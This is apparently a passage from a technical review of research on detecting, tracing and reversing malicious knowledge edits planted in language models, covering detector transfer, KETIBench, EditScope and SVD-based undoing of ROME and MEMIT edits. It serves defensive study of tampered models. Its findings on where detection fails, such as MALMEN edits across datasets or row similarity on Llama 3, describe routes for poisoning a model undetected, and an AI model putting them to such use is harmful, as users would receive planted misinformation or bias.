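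Access to output probabilities has become less consistent. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the interfaces of OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20, Grok's returned eight, Gemini's returned a number they couldn't determine, and Claude's returned none. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI now tells developers to stop requesting log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

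A documented setting may not work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that the earlier models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the highest probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 returned 20 but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

Google has stopped returning output probabilities from some of its models. In the developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models no longer return the probabilities and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, wrote that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

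If an interface returns no probabilities, a user could in theory estimate them by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, as Youssef and colleagues point out. A thousand repetitions would estimate a probability of 0.5 to within about three percentage points, but a token with a probability of 0.001 would appear only about once. The method also assumes that the answer starts right after the prompt, and none of these experiments tested models that reason before answering.

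## Applying the detector to a model whose edits are unknown

A user who downloads a suspicious model has no labelled edits from it to train a detector on. Youssef and colleagues propose making the training edits in a related model. If the page for the hypothetical news summariser names GPT-J as its base, the user can download GPT-J, edit facts into it, train the detector on the result and then run it on the summariser. The two models need the same architecture so that the detector gets the same kind of inputs from both, and edits must affect those inputs similarly in each model.

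### Training on an edited relative

To test the idea, the researchers trained on edited versions of GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They then tested on edited versions of two public models that other developers had made from these by instruction tuning, GPT-JT and GPT2-XL LIMA. No fact appeared in both the training and the test set. With hidden states and output probabilities together, the detector reached these F1 scores, in per cent, with the same-model scores in brackets:

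| Editing method | GPT-JT, zsRE | GPT-JT, CounterFact | GPT2-XL LIMA, zsRE | GPT2-XL LIMA, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91.1 (98.0) | 92.5 (90.7) | 95.0 (96.6) | 91.6 (92.7) |
| MEMIT | 79.4 (88.7) | 79.1 (77.9) | 71.4 (74.2) | 77.2 (74.5) |
| MALMEN | 75.9 (76.0) | 69.6 (62.0) | 75.5 (70.4) | 71.8 (67.7) |

The score fell in six settings and rose in the other six, and the average hardly moved. The test left out MEND.

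F1 does not separately show that precision for ROME edits on zsRE fell from 98.6% in GPT-J to 87.1% in GPT-JT. Assuming half the test facts were edited, the false-alarm rate rose from about 1.4% to about 14%. At the higher rate, half of the detector's flags would be wrong if the pool held seven unedited facts for every edited one, compared with 70 at the lower rate.

Output probabilities were the more dependable feature in the same-model test, but they can also transfer badly. With probabilities alone, precision for ROME edits on zsRE fell from 94.6% in GPT-2 XL to 63.6% in the LIMA version, which means that the detector flagged about half of the unedited facts. Hidden states alone still gave an F1 of 95.4%. Instruction tuning may have changed how confident the model is in all its answers. This would explain why the control classifier, which was trained on probabilities from the unedited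 GPT-2 XL, labelled about nine in ten zsRE facts as edited when applied to the unedited LIMA version.

A user with the suspicious model's weights could also make the training edits in that model, although Youssef and colleagues don't test this. Some of the facts labelled *unedited* might then be the attacker's edits, but only a few if edits are rare.

GPT-JT and GPT2-XL LIMA are ready-made fine-tuned models, so the researchers presumably edited them after the fine-tuning. That order fits the summariser, whose maker controls both steps, but not the case of an honest developer who fine-tunes a model someone else already edited. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and others on what fine-tuning does to edits. Even if an edit survives fine-tuning, its trace in the hidden states may change.

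### When the attacker's facts look different

The user may also not know what kind of statement the attacker inserted. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained on edits from one dataset and tested on edits from the other, again training on the base model and testing on its relative. ROME edits remained easy to detect, with F1 between 82.7% and 90.8%. Compared with the table above, changing the dataset lowered F1 by 8 to 11 points when the test facts came from zsRE and by at most 3 when they came from CounterFact. For MEMIT edits, F1 fell by 1 to 6 points.

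Detection transferred much less well between datasets for MALMEN edits. A detector trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact had an F1 of 25.9% on the GPT-J pair and 6.8% on the GPT-2 XL pair. An F1 of 6.8% means that the detector found fewer than 4% of the edits, if at least half of its flags were correct. Training on CounterFact and testing on zsRE gave 63.7% and 62.1%, a little below the 66.7% for flagging everything. Youssef and colleagues suggest that MALMEN's changes are specific to the dataset.

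A detector trained on one style of fact may flag nothing in a heavily edited model. Training on both datasets together would be an easy precaution, although nobody has measured how much it helps.

### When the editing method is unknown

In all these tests the user knows which editing method the attacker used. Li and colleagues dropped that assumption and set a harder task. Their benchmark, KETIBench, has 1,157 prompts for editing and 275 left unedited. A classifier has to choose among six labels: factual update, misinformation, bias, offensive content, advice that encourages harmful behaviour, and unedited. Li and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 XL with three other methods, GRACE, FT-M and UnKE. FT-M fine-tunes part of a single layer on the new answers, and UnKE rewrites a layer so that it can also store free-form text.

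Eight kinds of classifier averaged an F1 of 74.5%. On hidden states, logistic regression scored between 76.7% and 84.7%, while AdaBoost, the classifier in the original detector, scored between 49.7% and 64.6%. When Li and colleagues replaced the editing prompts with paraphrases, AdaBoost's average rose from 58% to 76% and logistic regression's stayed at 82%, which narrowed the gap from 24 points to 6. The smaller gap is the relevant one because a real user would have only paraphrases, and it still favours logistic regression.

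However, these scores may depend little on the edits themselves. The labels differ in subject matter, so a classifier can often guess the label from the question. For example, a question about a religious group is more likely to belong to a bias edit than to a factual update. The edited and unedited prompts also came largely from different collections, so a classifier may be able to distinguish them by their wording.

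UnKE's edits to GPT-2 XL produced the intended answer in 1.4% of cases, the same rate as in the unedited model, yet logistic regression detected the edits with an F1 of 80.9%. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer scored 72.1% on the same edits, which means that much of the score can be reached without using any trace of the edit. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces that a classifier can recognise. This is still possible, because UnKE did change the weights.

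A better check is Li and colleagues' test on unedited models, where the correct label for every prompt is *unedited*. They report precision and recall averaged over the labels. Because only one label can be correct in this test, dividing the average recall by the average precision gives the share of prompts that the classifier labelled correctly. For the logistic regression trained on UnKE edits to GPT-2 XL, that share is about 18%. Traces of failed edits cannot explain the other 82%, since there were no edits. The 18% is also close to the 19% of KETIBench prompts that belong to the unedited class, as one would expect if the classifier sorted questions by topic and wording whether or not the model had been edited.

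Most of the other classifiers did little better. Li and colleagues tested 24 combinations of two classifiers, three training methods and four models. In 20 of them, the classifier recognised fewer than 30% of the prompts as unedited. The best result was 99%, from a classifier that used text and token probabilities and was trained on FT-M edits to Llama 3.1.

The same doubt affects Li and colleagues' cross-method tests, in which they trained classifiers on edits made by one method and tested them on edits made by another. They report that the classifiers usually kept more than 60% of their scores. This holds for 111 of the 144 comparisons if precision, recall and F1 count separately. F1 ranged from 7.2% to 82.2%, and logistic regression trained on FT-M edits never exceeded 46.1% on the other two methods. The classifier that used text and probabilities transferred better, scoring 75.2% to 80.3%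 after training on GRACE edits, but the questions' topics are the same for every editing method. Average F1 in these tests for the unedited class, which matters most for detection, was only 34% with logistic regression and 56% with text and probabilities.

Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic in EditRisk-Bench, writing that detectors need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to unseen ones. Their text and tables give no cross-method scores, so it is unclear how much performance drops, but Li and colleagues' figures for the unedited class also suggest poor generalisation.

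For now, a user who doesn't know which editing method was used would have to train a separate detector for each plausible method, and using several detectors will raise more false alarms. It also helps to run each detector on a model known to be unedited, such as the public base model. If a detector flags most facts there, its flags in the suspect model are weak evidence of editing.

Youssef and colleagues left the detection of facts inserted by ordinary fine-tuning for future work. Li and colleagues' work with FT-M also comes closest to testing this among these experiments. In Llama 3.1, FT-M trains one matrix in one layer for at most 25 steps, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many layers. Logistic regression scored 84.2% on these edits, but when applied to the original Llama 3.1, it recognised fewer than 2% of prompts as unedited. The high score is therefore weak evidence that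 a detector can recognise a fine-tuned fact.

### Working from the weights alone

Every detector so far needs a list of facts to test. In their tracing paper, Youssef and colleagues examine the edited matrix instead, so they don't need a list. They mostly study single edits made with ROME or its revised version, r-ROME.

The first job is to find out whether, and where, anyone has edited the model. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, so every row of the addition is a multiple of one vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these rows point in the same direction, and adding them makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. The researchers measure this with the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows,

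pcs(W) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where w₁ to wₙ are the rows of W. In GPT-2 XL, the value for the edited layer rose from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the relation in the edited fact. In GPT-J it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The edited matrices stood out clearly from the unedited matrices of all layers, so a user could compute the value for each layer and look for an outlier.

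The test fails on Llama 3, where about half the added rows point in each direction and the similarity stays close to zero. Youssef and colleagues also don't give a false-alarm rate or show how benign fine-tuning affects the measure.

Once the user knows which matrix to examine, a method called EditScope can recover the new object. The researchers give the model five made-up tokens in place of a prompt and insert an edited matrix. They then train the other weights in the same layer until the model outputs the object of that edit. After training on 600 edited matrices, each containing a different edit, the model has learned to read the object from a matrix it has not seen. For the Eiffel Tower edit, it should output "Berlin" without any mention of the tower. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over five runs:

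| Model | ROME | ROME, new relations | r-ROME | r-ROME, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

EditScope also recovered more than 99% of objects from MEND edits. For MEMIT edits, it recovered 91% in Qwen2.5 and 66% in Mistral 7B. It recovered fewer than 3% for AlphaEdit, a later locate-and-edit method.

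The 600 training edits start from the same original weights as the test edits, but a user who has those weights can find the update by subtracting them from the edited weights. Like the detector, EditScope would be most useful if someone could train it on a public base model and apply it to a related fine-tuned model, but the study doesn't test that.

The object is also only part of the fact, and the user still needs the relation and the subject. A separate classifier that predicted the relation from the edited matrix, choosing among 30 relations, was right in 65% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. To find the subject, the user could collect prompts that the model answers with "Berlin" and run the detector on them, but these facts would all share an object, which lowers the detector's precision.

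### Undoing an edit without knowing it

Removing an edit turns out to need less information than identifying it. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ.

Because a ROME edit makes the new object so prominent, Youssef and colleagues expected its update to appear among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The figure was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the update was spread over several pieces. To undo the edit, the researchers delete the first k pieces and keep the rest. They tested 310 ROME edits and counted how often the next token matched the original model's and how often the edited object remained. These are the best results for each model:

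| Model | Pieces deleted | Original output returns (%) | Edited object remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

A user cannot pick the best k this way without the original model's answers. This hardly matters for ROME, since deleting 15 pieces comes within two points of the best result in all four models. In Llama 3, deleting 15 pieces also kept the edited model's scores on six language tasks about the same.

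The best number of pieces to delete is different for other editing methods. For MEND edits, deleting one piece works best and restores 74% of the original outputs in GPT-2 XL, while deleting three restores only 20%. For 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, the best results were between 47% and 67%, after deleting between 105 and 1,065 pieces. The user therefore still needs to know the editing method to choose how many pieces to delete.

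Deleting pieces can also help show whether a model has been edited at all. Youssef and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia, generated five tokens after each with every k from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations for each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 with its original weights and 2.46 after a ROME edit. For Llama 3 the averages were 1.36 and 1.84, so this test detects some difference in the model where row similarity fails. They don't set a threshold for deciding that a model has been edited, or report how often an unedited model would exceed one.

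The shared mask that Holmov and colleagues trained is another way to undo edits without knowing which facts were edited. Across three models, such masks ranked the original object above the new one again for 68% to 82% of unseen ROME and MEMIT edits, and restored the original model's top answer in 60% to 78% of cases. The unseen edits came from the same ten relations as the training edits. Training the mask also requires the original model's outputs. Someone with the public base model could train a mask on it and try that mask on a related model they suspect was edited, but Holmov and colleagues tested each mask only on the model they trained it for.
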